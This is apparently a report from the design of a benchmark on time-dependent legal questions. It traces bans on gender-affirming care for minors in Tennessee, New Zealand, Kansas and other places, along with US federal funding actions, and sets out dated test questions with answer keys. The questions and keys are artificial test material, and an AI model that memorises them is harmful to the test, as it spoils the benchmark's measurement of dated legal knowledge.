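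The outcome depended largely on how closely the judges should examine SB1. A law that classifies people by sex gets intermediate scrutiny, meaning the state must show that the classification is substantially related to an important objective. Most other laws get rational basis review and survive if there is any reasonably conceivable justification for them. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that SB1 classifies patients by age and medical use, so rational basis review applied, and the law satisfied it.

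The majority tested whether SB1 turned on sex by imagining a transgender boy who wants testosterone for gender dysphoria. If his sex at birth had been male, the law would still have denied him the drug, because he would still have lacked a diagnosis that it accepts. The dissenters thought the law plainly turned on sex. Judge White had made a similar argument in 2023, that a teenager identified as male at birth could receive testosterone to conform to a male identity but one identified as female could not. Both comparisons change the teenager's sex, but the majority's keeps the diagnosis fixed and White's keeps the purpose of the treatment fixed. Much of the disagreement comes from that difference.

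The Supreme Court left several questions open, including whether SB1 violates parents' right to direct their children's medical care. The families had argued that it does, and the ACLU's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023) asked the Court to consider this, but the Court took only the equal-protection question. The statement "The Supreme Court rejected the parents' rights claim" is therefore false, although the Sixth Circuit had rejected the claim when it reversed the injunction.

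The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) identifies other questions the ruling left open. The majority did not decide whether laws that do classify by transgender status deserve closer scrutiny, though Justices Barrett, Thomas and Alito would have held that they do not. It also did not decide whether the reasoning of *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 ruling on employment discrimination, extends to equal-protection cases. The effect on restrictions for adults was also unclear. The Court told a lower court to reconsider a ruling against limits on insurance coverage in West Virginia and North Carolina, without deciding whether the limits were constitutional. *Skrmetti* did not require any state to adopt a ban.

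This list was current on 1 July 2025. The Court then agreed to hear two cases on transgender athletes, which could have settled some of these questions, so a test question about what remained open should include a date too. "Upheld" should also be used carefully, because the case reached the Court as a dispute over a preliminary injunction, not after a full trial. For a question about the lawsuit after June 2025, the district court's docket is the first place to check.

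It is clearer that the ruling did not create a new ban. The ACLU (2025), whose lawyers represented the families, told reporters on the day of the ruling that SB1 "can remain in effect". It had good reason to emphasise the harm of the decision, but it still did not describe the ban as new. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 68-33-103* (2026) still lists the prohibition.

### Laws on helping minors, 2024 to 2026

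SB1 applies to treatment in Tennessee or of a minor who is there, so it does not stop a teenager from seeking treatment in another state. In 2024 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2782, which restricts who can help minors make such trips. It became law on 28 May and took effect on 1 July (FastDemocracy, 2024). Under *Tenn. Code § 68-33-110*, nobody may intentionally "recruit, harbor, or transport" an unemancipated minor within Tennessee for a procedure that SB1 prohibits, wherever the procedure is to take place. Parents, guardians with authority over the child's healthcare and adults who have their permission are exempt.

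Press reports could mislead a question writer. AP's *Governor Lee OKs penalizing adults who help minors receive abortions, gender-affirming care* (2024) has the right effective date, but an earlier AP report described the gender-affirming care bill as "criminalizing" these adults. The official summary of the enacted law refers to a civil cause of action, which lets someone sue for damages, so a question about the law's prison sentence would have a false premise. Lee signed a similarly worded bill on abortion the same day, and a model might well confuse the two. AP expected legal challenges to both, so an answer key for any date after 1 July 2024 needs a check for injunctions.

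The 2024 section also appears in Justia's *2023 Tennessee Code* (2023), as a new, unnumbered section. A search tool that relied on the edition's year would date the rule to 2023, before the legislature had considered the bill.

Coverage of the 2024 and 2026 laws does not mention Tennessee passing another law in 2025 on helping minors obtain care. This is weak evidence that none passed, so whoever writes the answer key should check the 2025 session's public chapters (the official texts of new laws).

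In 2026 the legislature passed measures that would stop doctors from asking about a minor's gender identity without a parent's consent, let people unhappy with their treatment sue providers, and require clinics to report on patients who receive gender-affirming care, WKMS reported in *Tennessee to track transgender patients, put trans women in male prisons* (3 May 2026). Lee had signed some of that session's bills by that date, and others had yet to reach him. The reporting bill carried fines of up to $150,000 and a licence suspension of at least six months, according to NewsChannel 5's *ACLU-TN urges Gov. Lee to veto trans healthcare registry bill*.

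*New State Laws Taking Effect July 1* (Akers and Herner, 2026) includes gender-affirming care among its topics. At least one of the measures on this care therefore probably took effect on 1 July 2026, but confirming which would require checking the official text of each. As reported, none of them lets a Tennessee doctor start a minor on the drugs that SB1 bans.

### Questions about the law, the lawsuit and a false premise

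For each date, the set should include one question about the law and another about the litigation, since a model can get one right and the other wrong. A third question contains a false premise. The questions below use two dates, one when the ban was in force and one when a judge had partly blocked it.

| No. | Question | What a correct reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On 5 December 2024, could a doctor in Nashville lawfully start a 15-year-old on testosterone for gender dysphoria? | No. SB1 prohibited it, and the state had been able to enforce that ban since July 2023. |
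| 2 | On 5 December 2024, had the US Supreme Court ruled on SB1? | No. It had heard argument the day before. The latest ruling on the law was the Sixth Circuit's, in the state's favour, from September 2023. |
| 3 | Why did it become illegal in June 2025 for Tennessee doctors to start minors on puberty blockers? | It did not. The ban dates from July 2023. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected an equal-protection challenge to it. |
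| 4 | On 5 July 2023, could Tennessee officials enforce the state's ban on hormones for minors with gender dysphoria? | No. A federal judge had blocked enforcement on 28 June. |
| 5 | On 5 July 2023, had an appeals court ruled on that injunction? | No. The Sixth Circuit suspended it on 8 July. |
| 6 | Which court lifted the block on Tennessee's ban on gender surgery for minors? | None. No court had blocked it, and it took effect on 1 July 2023. |

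A correct reply to Question 3 has to reject the question's assumption. "Because the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban" should fail because it confirms the user's mistake, even though the Court did uphold the ban in June 2025. A reply that rejects the assumption but dates the ban to 2024 is better, though still wrong. The scoring scheme should set the penalty for each error. For the start of the ban, a grader should accept 1 July 2023, the effective date, or 8 July, when the state could first enforce the part about drugs.

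Question 3 can also partly test a closed-book model whose training ended before June 2025. Such a model can't describe the ruling, but it should be able to state that the ban was already in force. If its answer includes this and adds that the model has no information about June 2025, the answer corrects the premise, and the grader can record the missing ruling separately.

Models may also learn to reject the premise of any question that begins with "why did". Each false-premise question therefore needs a matching question with a true premise, such as "Why did it become illegal in July 2023 for Tennessee doctors to start minors on puberty blockers?" If a model rejects both premises, its rejection of the false one is not evidence that it has the date right.

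Question 1 can reveal the same mistake without a misleading prompt. If a model answers yes for 5 December 2024 and no for 19 June 2025, it probably treats the Supreme Court's ruling as the start of the ban.

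## Bans that courts suspended, restored or struck down

The Supreme Court's ruling on Tennessee's ban did not change what care patients there could get. Judges in New Zealand, Kansas and Montana, however, stopped governments from enforcing bans on puberty blockers. After some of these orders, the correct answer to a test question was the same as before the ban. This creates a scoring problem because a model with no information about the ban can answer correctly by accident.

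### New Zealand: in force but not enforced

New Zealand's government banned new prescriptions of puberty blockers for gender dysphoria or gender incongruence in children and adolescents through regulations under its Medicines Act. The Governor-General's stand-in signed the regulations on 17 November 2025, health minister Simeon Brown announced them on 19 November, and the official Gazette published them the next day. A 28-day rule set the start date at 19 December, according to the High Court of New Zealand's *Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa Incorporated v Minister of Health* (2025). The ban exempted anyone whose doctor had prescribed the drugs for these purposes before that date, and it did not cover other uses, such as treating abnormally early puberty.

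The Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa (PATHA) challenged the regulations on 1 December and asked the court to order the minister to suspend them in the meantime. On 17 December, two days before the start date, Justice Wilkinson-Smith declined to make that order because it could bring the court into conflict with the Executive Council, the body of ministers that advises on regulations. She instead declared that the Crown "should take no steps to enforce" the regulations until the court had decided the case.

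Press accounts disagree about whether the ban took effect. *High Court Pauses Puberty Blockers Ban in Aotearoa Pending Review* (Gay Express, 2025) reported that the court had delayed the ban, and *High Court overturns puberty blocker restrictions* (Oliver, 2026) reported that interim orders had "halted" rules due to take effect on 19 December. But *High Court rules puberty blocker ban for trans youth is unlawful* (Sugg, 2026) reported that the ban "prevented" doctors from issuing new prescriptions.

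The best evidence is in the Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa Incorporated v Minister of Health* (2026), which quotes the health ministry's website as saying that the regulations "are in force from 19 December 2025". The court wrote, more cautiously, that they "may be 'in force'" but that the Crown was not to enforce them. Since no court had stopped them from starting, the regulations almost certainly came into force on that date, but the Crown could not enforce them before the final judgment. The statement that they never came into force is therefore wrong, and "prevented" is too strong. "Never took effect" could mean either that they never came into force or that they were never enforced, so test questions should avoid it.

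Gay Express also called the order an injunction. The Court of Appeal explains that New Zealand courts do not issue injunctions against the Crown, which is expected to obey a declaration, but a grader should probably accept the word as ordinary shorthand. More seriously, the same article reverses the ban by saying the regulations would limit the drugs "solely to those diagnosed with gender incongruence", the group the ban was aimed at. A search tool that retrieved this page could pass the mistake on to a model.

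It is harder to say whether a doctor could lawfully write a new prescription in March 2026. PATHA argued that the declaration did not bind private prosecutors or professional disciplinary bodies, and that the Medical Council's guidance calls it unethical to provide illegal treatment. The Court of Appeal replied on 5 February 2026 that it would be "extraordinary" for a public body to assist such a complaint, and said the same of a private prosecution. It dismissed PATHA's appeal because it thought the existing order gave enough protection, and did not decide whether a court can suspend regulations while a case is pending. As with Tennessee in the first week of July 2023, a test question about what the authorities could enforce is safer than one about what was lawful. What clinics did is a separate question, since Wilkinson-Smith expected doctors to rely on her order only in extreme circumstances.

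On 21 October 2026, Justice La Hood of the High Court of New Zealand gave the final judgment in *Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa Inc v Minister of Health* (2026), concluding that the minister's decision was unlawful and that the regulations should be set aside. The people consulted would not have understood that the ministry was considering a ban on new prescriptions, and the ministry had not directly consulted gender-diverse young people. The judge also found unjustified discrimination on the ground of disability, because young people with other conditions could still get the same drugs. The ground of discrimination is worth a test question because a model might well give it as gender identity or sex.

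La Hood accepted a rational basis for limiting some patients' access to puberty blockers but found a complete ban for new patients disproportionate, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Puberty blocker restrictions for gender-diverse youth overturned by High Court*. PATHA's secretary told the paper it was now "a matter of law" that restricting trans young people's access is discriminatory, which goes further than the judgment did.

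| Date | Regulations in force? | Could the Crown enforce them? | Set aside by a court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | No, not yet | No | No |
| 1 March 2026 | Yes, according to the health ministry | No | No |
| 1 November 2026 | No | No | Yes |

The enforcement column has the same answer on all three dates. A model with no information about the regulations would answer the enforcement question correctly each time, so the test also needs questions from the other two columns.

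The answer in the March 2026 row could also be disputed. The Otago Daily Times reports that the court found the regulations "unlawful and invalid", and courts in common-law countries often treat invalid regulations as never having had legal effect. If that applies here, someone could argue after October 2026 that nothing was in force in March. The answer key should therefore include a note that it records the law as the authorities applied it on the day. Question writers should check paragraphs 266 to 269 of the judgment, which deal with relief, for anything on this point. Asking whether a court had set the regulations aside by 1 March 2026 avoids the difficulty, because the answer is no on either view.

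The government had not clearly accepted the result. Oliver reported that Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, would demand an immediate appeal, while Brown said he would take advice and the government remained committed to new safeguards. News searches found no report of an appeal, but their newest result was dated 18 November 2026. That is reasonable evidence for an answer key dated 1 November but poor evidence for one dated in December, since there could have been an appeal or a new consultation by then.

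Even dates taken from court documents need checking. The Court of Appeal's judgment twice gives the start of the full hearing as 6 May 2025, six months before the regulations existed. The year must have been meant as 2026, and the hearing took place on 13 to 15 July 2026. An amendment clarifying that the ban did not apply to adults has two dates. The courts use 1 December 2025, whereas *The architecture of exception*, an article in the New Zealand Medical Journal, uses 4 December, when the amendment was published. Both are correct, so a test question needs to specify which date is meant.

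### Kansas: when an old answer becomes right again

Kansas shows the problem more clearly because the state could enforce its ban for a long period. The legislature passed Senate Bill 63 (SB 63) in January 2025, the governor vetoed it, and legislators overrode the veto in February. In mid-May 2026, Judge Carl Folsom of the Douglas County District Court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the parts on puberty blockers and hormones, according to KCUR's *Judge halts Kansas ban on gender-affirming care for minors*. The article says he ruled on a Friday, probably 15 May, but the answer key should use the date on the order.

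Folsom relied on the Kansas constitution. He thought the families would probably show that SB 63 infringed a right to personal autonomy, and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on Tennessee's ban was about the federal Constitution, so it did not settle this argument.

A test question might be whether Kansas officials can penalise a doctor in Wichita for starting a 15-year-old on puberty blockers for gender dysphoria. The correct answer was no on 1 January 2025, yes on 1 March 2026 and no again on 1 June 2026. The table shows replies from four hypothetical models.

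| What the model knows | 1 January 2025 (key: no) | 1 March 2026 (key: yes) | 1 June 2026 (key: no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after 2024 | No, right | No, wrong | No, right |
| The ban but not the court order | No, right | Yes, right | Yes, wrong |
| Both, with their dates | No, right | Yes, right | No, right |
| Both, but it applies the latest position to every date | No, right | No, wrong | No, right |

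On the June question alone, the model with no training data after 2024 scores higher than the one whose training data includes the ban. A tester who compared closed-book models by training cutoff would see accuracy fall and then recover as cutoffs got later, and might conclude that the middle model was worse, even though its training data covers more Kansas law than the oldest model's.

The March question fixes part of this, because a model that has no information about SB 63 gets it wrong. But so does a model that has information about the injunction and wrongly applies it to the past, and both answer no on all three dates. A question about the court order separates them: "On 1 June 2026, what court order, if any, limited enforcement of Kansas's law on puberty blockers for minors?" Only the second model, which has recency bias, can name Folsom's order. Newer documents would do little for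 that model, so the tester should look at how it handles dates.

It also helps if the answer key records the legal position along with the yes or no. Kansas has had three positions since the start of 2025: no ban, a ban the state could enforce, and a ban partly blocked by a judge. The first and third both give the answer "no". If a model says that officials could not act on 1 June 2026 because Kansas had no such law, its explanation is outdated even though its "no" matches the key. If the model answers only "no", it is correct, but the tester can't tell why it gave that answer.

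The test could also ask about surgery in Kansas. The Movement Advancement Project, a think tank that opposes these bans, lists Kansas among the states that ban both medication and surgery, and KCUR describes the injunction as covering only puberty blockers and hormones. If the order confirms this, officials could still penalise a surgeon on 1 June 2026. A model with no knowledge after 2024 would get that wrong, so the surgery question could reveal accidentally correct answers about medication without asking about an earlier date. As in the earlier cases, the questions should specify a new patient.

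The Movement Advancement Project still listed the Kansas ban as blocked on 12 June 2026. The state's attorney general, Kris Kobach, had promised to appeal, and a higher court could have stayed the injunction since then. The answer key therefore has no support after June, and someone has to read the court docket before the test set can include a question about the ban's status "now".

### Arkansas, Montana, North Dakota and Queensland

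Montana also has a ban that officials cannot enforce. According to the Movement Advancement Project, a judge temporarily blocked it in September 2023, and another ruling found it unconstitutional in May 2025. KFF's *Policy Tracker*, updated on 19 May 2026, says the Montana case rests on the state constitution, so the Supreme Court's ruling upholding Tennessee's ban did not directly affect it. A question about 1 July 2025 would catch a model that answers as if that ruling had put every state's ban in force. The trackers call the Montana block permanent, meaning that it was ordered at the end of a case, though a higher court can still reverse it.

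Arkansas was the first state to pass such a law, in 2021, and a federal court then blocked it. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, appears to have reversed the injunction in August 2025, although its opinion in *Brandt v. Griffin* needs checking before the date goes into an answer key. If so, a model relying only on headlines from 2021 would correctly say in 2026 that Arkansas bans the treatment, despite having missed both the injunction and its reversal. A question dated during the injunction would reveal this gap, as the March question does for Kansas, but here the correct answer is that the state could not enforce its ban.

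North Dakota's Supreme Court reportedly upheld the state's ban on 17 September 2026. The Movement Advancement Project did not list the ban as blocked in June, so the ruling probably changed the answers to questions about the lawsuit but not about treatment, much as in Tennessee. The court's opinion should be the source for both the date and the effect.

Queensland's ban is hard to represent in a test set that records changes by the day. In October 2025, a court reportedly quashed the state's directive against puberty blockers in its public health service, and the government reissued it the same day. If so, the correct answer for that day depends on the hour. A new patient would have faced the same ban the day before and the day after, but under different directives. Once a question writer has the judgment and the text of both directives, they can ask about either of those days, or about how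 many directives there had been by the end of the month.

The Queensland restriction was still in place in November 2026. QNews' *Victorian Liberal and Nationals will follow 'Queensland's approach' to puberty blockers* reported that the state would keep it despite interim national advice supporting puberty blockers for some patients. QNews describes a ban "in the public health system", so the test answer "Queensland banned puberty blockers" would be too broad.

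The table turns some of these cases into questions, with the mistake each is meant to catch.

| Question | Key | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 March 2026, had New Zealand's regulations on puberty blockers come into force? | Yes, on 19 December 2025 | Treating the bar on enforcement as a delay to the start |
| On 1 March 2026, could the Crown enforce them? | No, the High Court had declared that it should not | Assuming that a rule in force can be enforced |
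| On what ground did the High Court find discrimination in October 2026? | Disability | Guessing gender identity |
| On 1 March 2026, could Kansas officials penalise a doctor for starting a new 15-year-old patient on puberty blockers for gender dysphoria? | Yes | Not knowing SB 63, or applying the later injunction too early |
| Did the US Supreme Court's ruling of June 2025 allow Montana to enforce its ban? | No, a ruling under the state constitution still blocked it | Extending the Tennessee ruling to every state |

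### Two trackers and the number of states with bans

KFF's page is dated 19 May 2026, and the Movement Advancement Project's data are dated 12 June. The two can still be compared as of 19 May because the Project lists the month each court order began. Only the Kansas order's date is uncertain. Judging from KCUR's account and the calendar, it dates from a few days before 19 May.

| For 19 May 2026 | KFF | Movement Advancement Project |
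|---|---|---|
| Montana | Blocked | Blocked |
| Arkansas | Blocked | Banned, no block listed |
| Kansas | Not mentioned in the summary | Blocked |
| Blocked bans in total | 2 | 2 |

Both trackers list two blocked bans but agree on only one of the states, so comparing the totals would not have revealed the discrepancy. The missing Kansas order is understandable if it was four days old, but KFF also writes that the federal injunction in Arkansas "remains in place". If the Eighth Circuit did reverse that injunction in August 2025, the sentence had been wrong for about nine months when KFF last updated the page. KFF seems to have written the paragraph soon after the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2025, when the sentence would have been true, and later updated only other parts of the page. A model given this page on 19 May 2026 could reasonably have answered that Arkansas could not enforce its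 ban, and the page's date would have made the answer look current.

The trackers also show why published counts of states with bans differ. The Movement Advancement Project's figures for June 2026 support at least four totals:

- 24 states with a ban on medication that no court was blocking;
- 26 states that had enacted such a ban, including Kansas and Montana;
- 27 states if the count includes Arizona, which bans only surgery; and
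- 28 jurisdictions if it also includes Puerto Rico.

KFF's summary says that "25 bans remain in place" and then, after "However", that courts have blocked two. It is unclear whether the 25 include those two. KFF may have subtracted Montana and Arkansas from 27 enacted laws to get 25, but the wording could also mean that only 23 of the 25 bans are enforceable.

Similar choices may explain why Human Rights Watch and Campaign for Southern Equality published different totals in 2025, even though Kansas had enacted its ban before either count. A question could state the counting rule: "On 12 June 2026, how many US states, not counting territories, had enacted a ban on puberty blockers or hormones for minors with gender dysphoria, whether or not a court was blocking it?" The Movement Advancement Project's answer is 26. Asking for the list of states is still better, because a model could reach 26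 by wrongly including one state and leaving out another.

Neither tracker measures the care available, which some hospitals have cut under federal funding threats.

### Is a statute easier to date than a court ruling?

Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) chose South Korean law for their benchmark, *CALRK-Bench*, partly because they expected its changes to be easier to date. They argue that in a civil-law system, most rules are in written statutes, so it is relatively clear when each one applies. In common-law systems, which rely more on precedent, the law often changes gradually as judges reinterpret it, and a test writer may struggle to identify the day the answer changed.

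The cases in this section only partly fit that argument. New Zealand and the American states have common-law systems, yet their court orders are easy to date. Wilkinson-Smith's judgment records that she delivered it at 10 am. The regulations she considered have four different dates, for signing, announcement, publication and commencement. It is harder to say what her order did to a rule that was about to come into force and that the Crown could not then enforce.

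Of the benchmark's 100 questions about which version of the law applied, 92 concern changes made by courts (44 on rulings that a statute was unconstitutional and 48 on changes of precedent), and only 8 concern amendments by the legislature. Jung and colleagues could date the court changes because they chose explicit rulings and left out gradual or disputed changes. A change seems to be datable when an identifiable body made it in a single act, which a court can do as well as a parliament.

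The indirect effects of a ruling are harder to date. When the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban in June 2025, it did not rule on Arkansas's. KFF reasoned that the Arkansas injunction survived because it also rested on due process, a ground the Supreme Court had not considered. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about how long that reasoning would hold, and it did not become weak on a particular date. A test set can include questions about whether the injunction was in effect on a given day, but should leave out when it stopped being legally sound.

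*CALRK-Bench* also gives some evidence on how models handle a question dated before a change. Each question in this part of the test summarizes a real case and describes a legal change, so the model doesn't need to remember the change. It has to choose which of four options for the timing of the offence and the trial would produce the same outcome as in the case. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model and reasoning setting | Old rule governs | New rule governs |
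|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, low | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% |

Every model did worse when the old rule applied. Jung and colleagues think those questions are harder because the model has to consider the dates of the offence and the trial together. That may explain much of the gap, but difficulty alone should not push a score far below guessing. GPT-5 on its minimal setting and Llama seem to have favoured answers based on the new rule. More reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal but still left a gap of about 27 points. The test has only 100 questions, built from 54 precedents, and these models are no longer the strongest available, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would make the mistake. They are still a good reason to include questions such as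 the one about Kansas in March 2026, where the newest position gives the wrong answer.

The difference between the date of an act and the date of a trial also matters for treatment given while a court is blocking a ban. If a Kansas doctor prescribes puberty blockers in June 2026 and a higher court later lifts the injunction, it is unclear whether the doctor could be penalized, as it was in Tennessee. A test question about penalties therefore needs separate fields for the date of the prescription and the date of enforcement, and it should stay out of the test set until a court has answered it.

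## US federal pressure without a national ban

The American bans described so far are state laws. The federal government has tried to stop the same treatment across the country mainly by threatening hospitals' funding. Nearly all US hospitals take part in Medicare, which insures older and disabled people, and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. The two programmes cover nearly 140 million people, according to The Lund Report's *Federal judge rules against Trump administration gender affirming care case*. A hospital that fears losing Medicare and Medicaid funding may stop offering a treatment that is still legal, so the test set needs questions about funding as well as law and care.

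### An order, two proposed rules and a declaration

President Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 that told the government to cut funding for gender-affirming care for people under 19. An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not make it an offence for a doctor to prescribe a drug. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Children's Hospital Colorado still suspended the care in February 2025 because of the order, then resumed it later that month after a federal judge intervened. A judge can stop agencies from withholding money under an order without cancelling the order, so a test question about an order's status should specify which part it covers, and the answer key should come from the court's ruling.

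In December 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed one rule that would strip federal funding from hospitals that provide this care to minors, and another that would stop Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program from covering it, according to The Advocate's *Federal judge unloads on ‘unserious’ RFK Jr* (2026). Proposed rules have no legal force. After taking public comments, CMS may change them, drop them or issue final rules with effective dates. Even as final rules, these two would not prohibit the treatment. The first would make it ruinously expensive for a hospital to offer, and the second would leave some families to pay for it themselves.

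The third act had the most visible effect. On 18 December 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued a declaration that puberty blockers, hormones and surgery for minors with gender dysphoria were "neither safe nor effective" and failed to meet professionally recognised standards of care. A federal statute lets HHS exclude a provider from Medicare and Medicaid if its care falls below those standards. The declaration supplied grounds for exclusion but stated that excluding any provider would take a separate decision.

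In *Boe v. Children's Hospital Colorado* (Hood, 2026), the Colorado Supreme Court described the process for excluding the hospital. HHS must notify the hospital and let it respond. An exclusion would begin 20 days after the notice. The hospital could request a hearing before an administrative law judge, but the judge could not suspend the Secretary's decision in the meantime. The hospital could also ask a federal court to halt the exclusion. The majority thought these steps made the threat to the hospital speculative. The hospital was concerned that it might have to close if they did not prevent an exclusion.

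HHS described the declaration in two different ways. On the day he issued it, Kennedy told a news conference that it was "a clear directive" to providers, according to Raw Story's *'He acts with cruelty'*. In February 2026, the department's lawyers told a court that it was only his "non-binding opinion", according to their brief as quoted in State of Oregon's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend Judgment* (2026). "Was the declaration binding?" is therefore a poor test question for early 2026. A better question is "Did the declaration by itself exclude any hospital from Medicaid?", because the answer is clearly no.

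### The Oregon ruling

Oregon and other states sued over the declaration on 23 December 2025. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai of the federal district court in Oregon heard the case on 19 March 2026 and said from the bench that he would partly grant the states' request, according to Ropes & Gray's *Federal Court Deals Trump Administration Another Setback on Its Efforts to Curtail* (2026). His written opinion followed on 18 April. King & Spalding's *Health Headlines* (2026) reported that the 49-page opinion decided all four claims before him in the states' favour.

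The final judgment of the same day, *Judgment* (Kasubhai, 2026), found that Kennedy had exceeded his statutory authority, skipped the required procedure and acted contrary to law. It has three main parts:

- it vacates the declaration, meaning that it cancels it;
- it declares that HHS cannot set standards of care on its own that override those recognised in the states that sued; and
- it permanently bars HHS from enforcing the declaration, or any "materially similar policy", against providers in those states.

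Only the first part has no geographical limit in its wording. A hospital in Texas could point out that the declaration no longer existed, but the injunction did not protect the hospital. Kasubhai also did not rule on whether the treatment is safe or effective, so it is wrong to say that a federal court found puberty blockers safe in this case, just as it was wrong to say that the British court found them unsafe.

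Between 19 March and 17 April 2026, Kasubhai had announced a decision but had not yet vacated anything. The Colorado Sun reported that Children's Hospital Colorado gave this as one reason for not resuming care in March. A question dated in that period should ask either what the judge had said or what he had formally ordered.

Sources also differ on how many states sued. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge blocks HHS from reimplementing gender care policy in 21 states* lists 21, plus the District of Columbia, while Fox News wrote that 19 "originally" sued. The states filed an amended complaint on 6 January, which may have added some. A question about the number should specify whether it refers to the complaint or the judgment.

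On 18 May the federal government asked Kasubhai to narrow the judgment. He refused on 17 September, according to *AG Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement on behalf of Oregon's attorney general. On 18 September, the list of major filings in Georgetown Law's *State of Oregon et al v. Kennedy et al* showed no notice of appeal. That is weak evidence about whether there will be an appeal by December, because the federal government normally has 60 days to appeal after a ruling on such a motion, so the deadline would be about 16 November.

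| Federal act | Legal force | Last documented status | Check before writing a key for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2025 | Instructs agencies | A judge blocked at least part of it in February 2025 | Text of the order and the court dockets |
| Two CMS proposals, December 2025 | None unless made final | Still pending in late April 2026 | Federal Register, where agencies publish final rules |
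| Kennedy declaration, 18 December 2025 | Policy statement that could support an exclusion | Vacated 18 April 2026; judge refused to narrow the ruling on 17 September | Oregon docket and the Ninth Circuit's |

Both CMS proposals were still pending in April 2026, and the table has no record of CMS finalising or dropping either one. A question dated 1 March 2026 is therefore safe. The test set should leave out questions about the proposals' status in December until somebody has checked, because CMS could have finalised or dropped them in the eight months after April.

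### Hospitals that stopped where the care was legal

The Oregon opinion reportedly records that more than 40 hospital systems had suspended gender-affirming care for minors by 11 February 2026. The passage appears in LGB Courage Coalition's *The Weekly News Roundup* (2026), a newsletter that welcomed the suspensions. According to Raw Story, the number came from a social-media post by HHS's general counsel. HHS officials were claiming credit for the suspensions and had reason to count generously, and the judge may have quoted the figure without checking it. A test question could reasonably cover the number given in the opinion, but not how many hospitals had actually stopped.

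The individual cases are firmer evidence. The Miami Herald's *Doctors at Children's Hospital Colorado won't provide gender-affirming care, fearing federal retaliation* lists seven other institutions that have stopped treating minors under federal pressure since 2025, including NYU Langone, Children's Hospital Los Angeles and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. All seven are in states that sued over the declaration or in the District of Columbia, which joined the suit. Some may have stopped before Kennedy issued the declaration, so the list does not show the effect of the declaration alone.

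Hospitals can also change their policies faster than legislatures change laws. Children's Minnesota paused its programme on 27 February 2026 and resumed it in April. A model that had learned only about the pause would be wrong about the hospital by May, even though Minnesota's law had not changed.

### Children's Hospital Colorado

Colorado law protects access to gender-affirming care. In 2025 the hospital treated 257 children with puberty blockers and 549 with hormones for gender dysphoria. HHS's general counsel announced on 30 December 2025 that he was referring the hospital to the department's inspector general, the office that handles exclusions. The hospital announced its pause on 2 January 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Supreme Court signals intervention in dispute over treatment for trans children* (2026). According to the dissent in the Colorado Supreme Court, the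 hospital told patients on 5 January. Both dates may be right, and a test question can avoid asking about the days between them.

Almost half of the hospital's patients had Medicaid, and commercial insurers also require hospitals to participate in the federal programmes. If excluded from those programmes, the hospital would have lost most of its patients, including cancer and transplant patients. Its pause covered puberty blockers and hormones only for transgender patients under 18. Patients aged 18 and over could still get them, as could younger patients who needed them for other conditions. The question "Did the hospital stop prescribing puberty blockers?" is therefore too broad.

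Four patients sued on 20 January under the state's anti-discrimination law. Judge Ericka Englert of the Denver District Court thought they would probably win but refused an injunction on 13 February, because an exclusion could have caused many more children to lose their care. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed her decision five to two on 18 May. Justice Hood wrote for the majority that if courts compared numbers of patients, minorities would always lose, and that the patients' harm was actual while the hospital's was speculative. Justice Boatright dissented, writing that the hospital had acted because of the federal threat, not because of its patients' gender identity.

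That ruling did not bring the care back. Manhattan Institute's *Pediatric Gender Medicine Faces Legal and Policy Shifts in the U.S* says the court "restored access", which seemed a natural reading in May. The same summary gives the executive order's age limit, under 19, as the hospital's, and says Boatright defended a lower-court injunction that Englert had refused to grant. The court found a reasonable probability that the patients would prove the hospital had discriminated, but it did not finally decide that question.

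Englert then issued the injunction. On 15 June the hospital announced that it was offering the care again but that none of its doctors would provide it, as KUNC's *Children’s Hospital doctors refuse to provide gender-affirming care to trans youth* (2026) reported. The doctors work for the University of Colorado's medical school and decide for themselves what to prescribe. They feared losing their licences or facing criminal charges because a federal grand jury in Texas was issuing subpoenas about such care. In The Advocate's *Children's Hospital Colorado resumes trans care*, the families' lawyer, Paula Greisen, called the hospital's account false and said the board had told staff to stop and was now blaming them.

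The families asked the Denver court to hold the hospital in contempt. In September a judge found that the hospital had complied with the injunction, according to *Colo. Judge Declines To Sanction Hospital In Gender Care Suit* (Konieczny, 2026). The Supreme Court had already said in May that the hospital could define which services it offered but could not force doctors to prescribe. On 29 October the Supreme Court declined to review the judge's finding, and the families appealed to the Colorado Court of Appeals, as *Youth File Fresh Appeal In Colo. Hospital Gender Care Suit* (Konieczny, 2026) reported on 3 November.

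### Three questions about one patient

The three questions below concern a 15-year-old in Aurora, Colorado, who is already a patient of the hospital's gender clinic and seeks testosterone for gender dysphoria. Specifying an existing patient is safer because the hospital reportedly resumed care in February 2025 only for minors it had already treated.

| Question | Key for 1 March 2026 | Key for 1 July 2026 |
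|---|---|---|
| Did state or federal law prohibit a doctor from prescribing it? | No | No |
| Could the hospital lose federal money for providing it? | Yes, HHS had threatened exclusion and referred this hospital, but had agreed to exclude nobody yet | Not on the basis of the declaration, which a court had vacated; HHS could still try other grounds |
| Did Children's Hospital Colorado offer it? | No, it had suspended the care in January | Its policy allowed it, but no doctor there was prescribing it |

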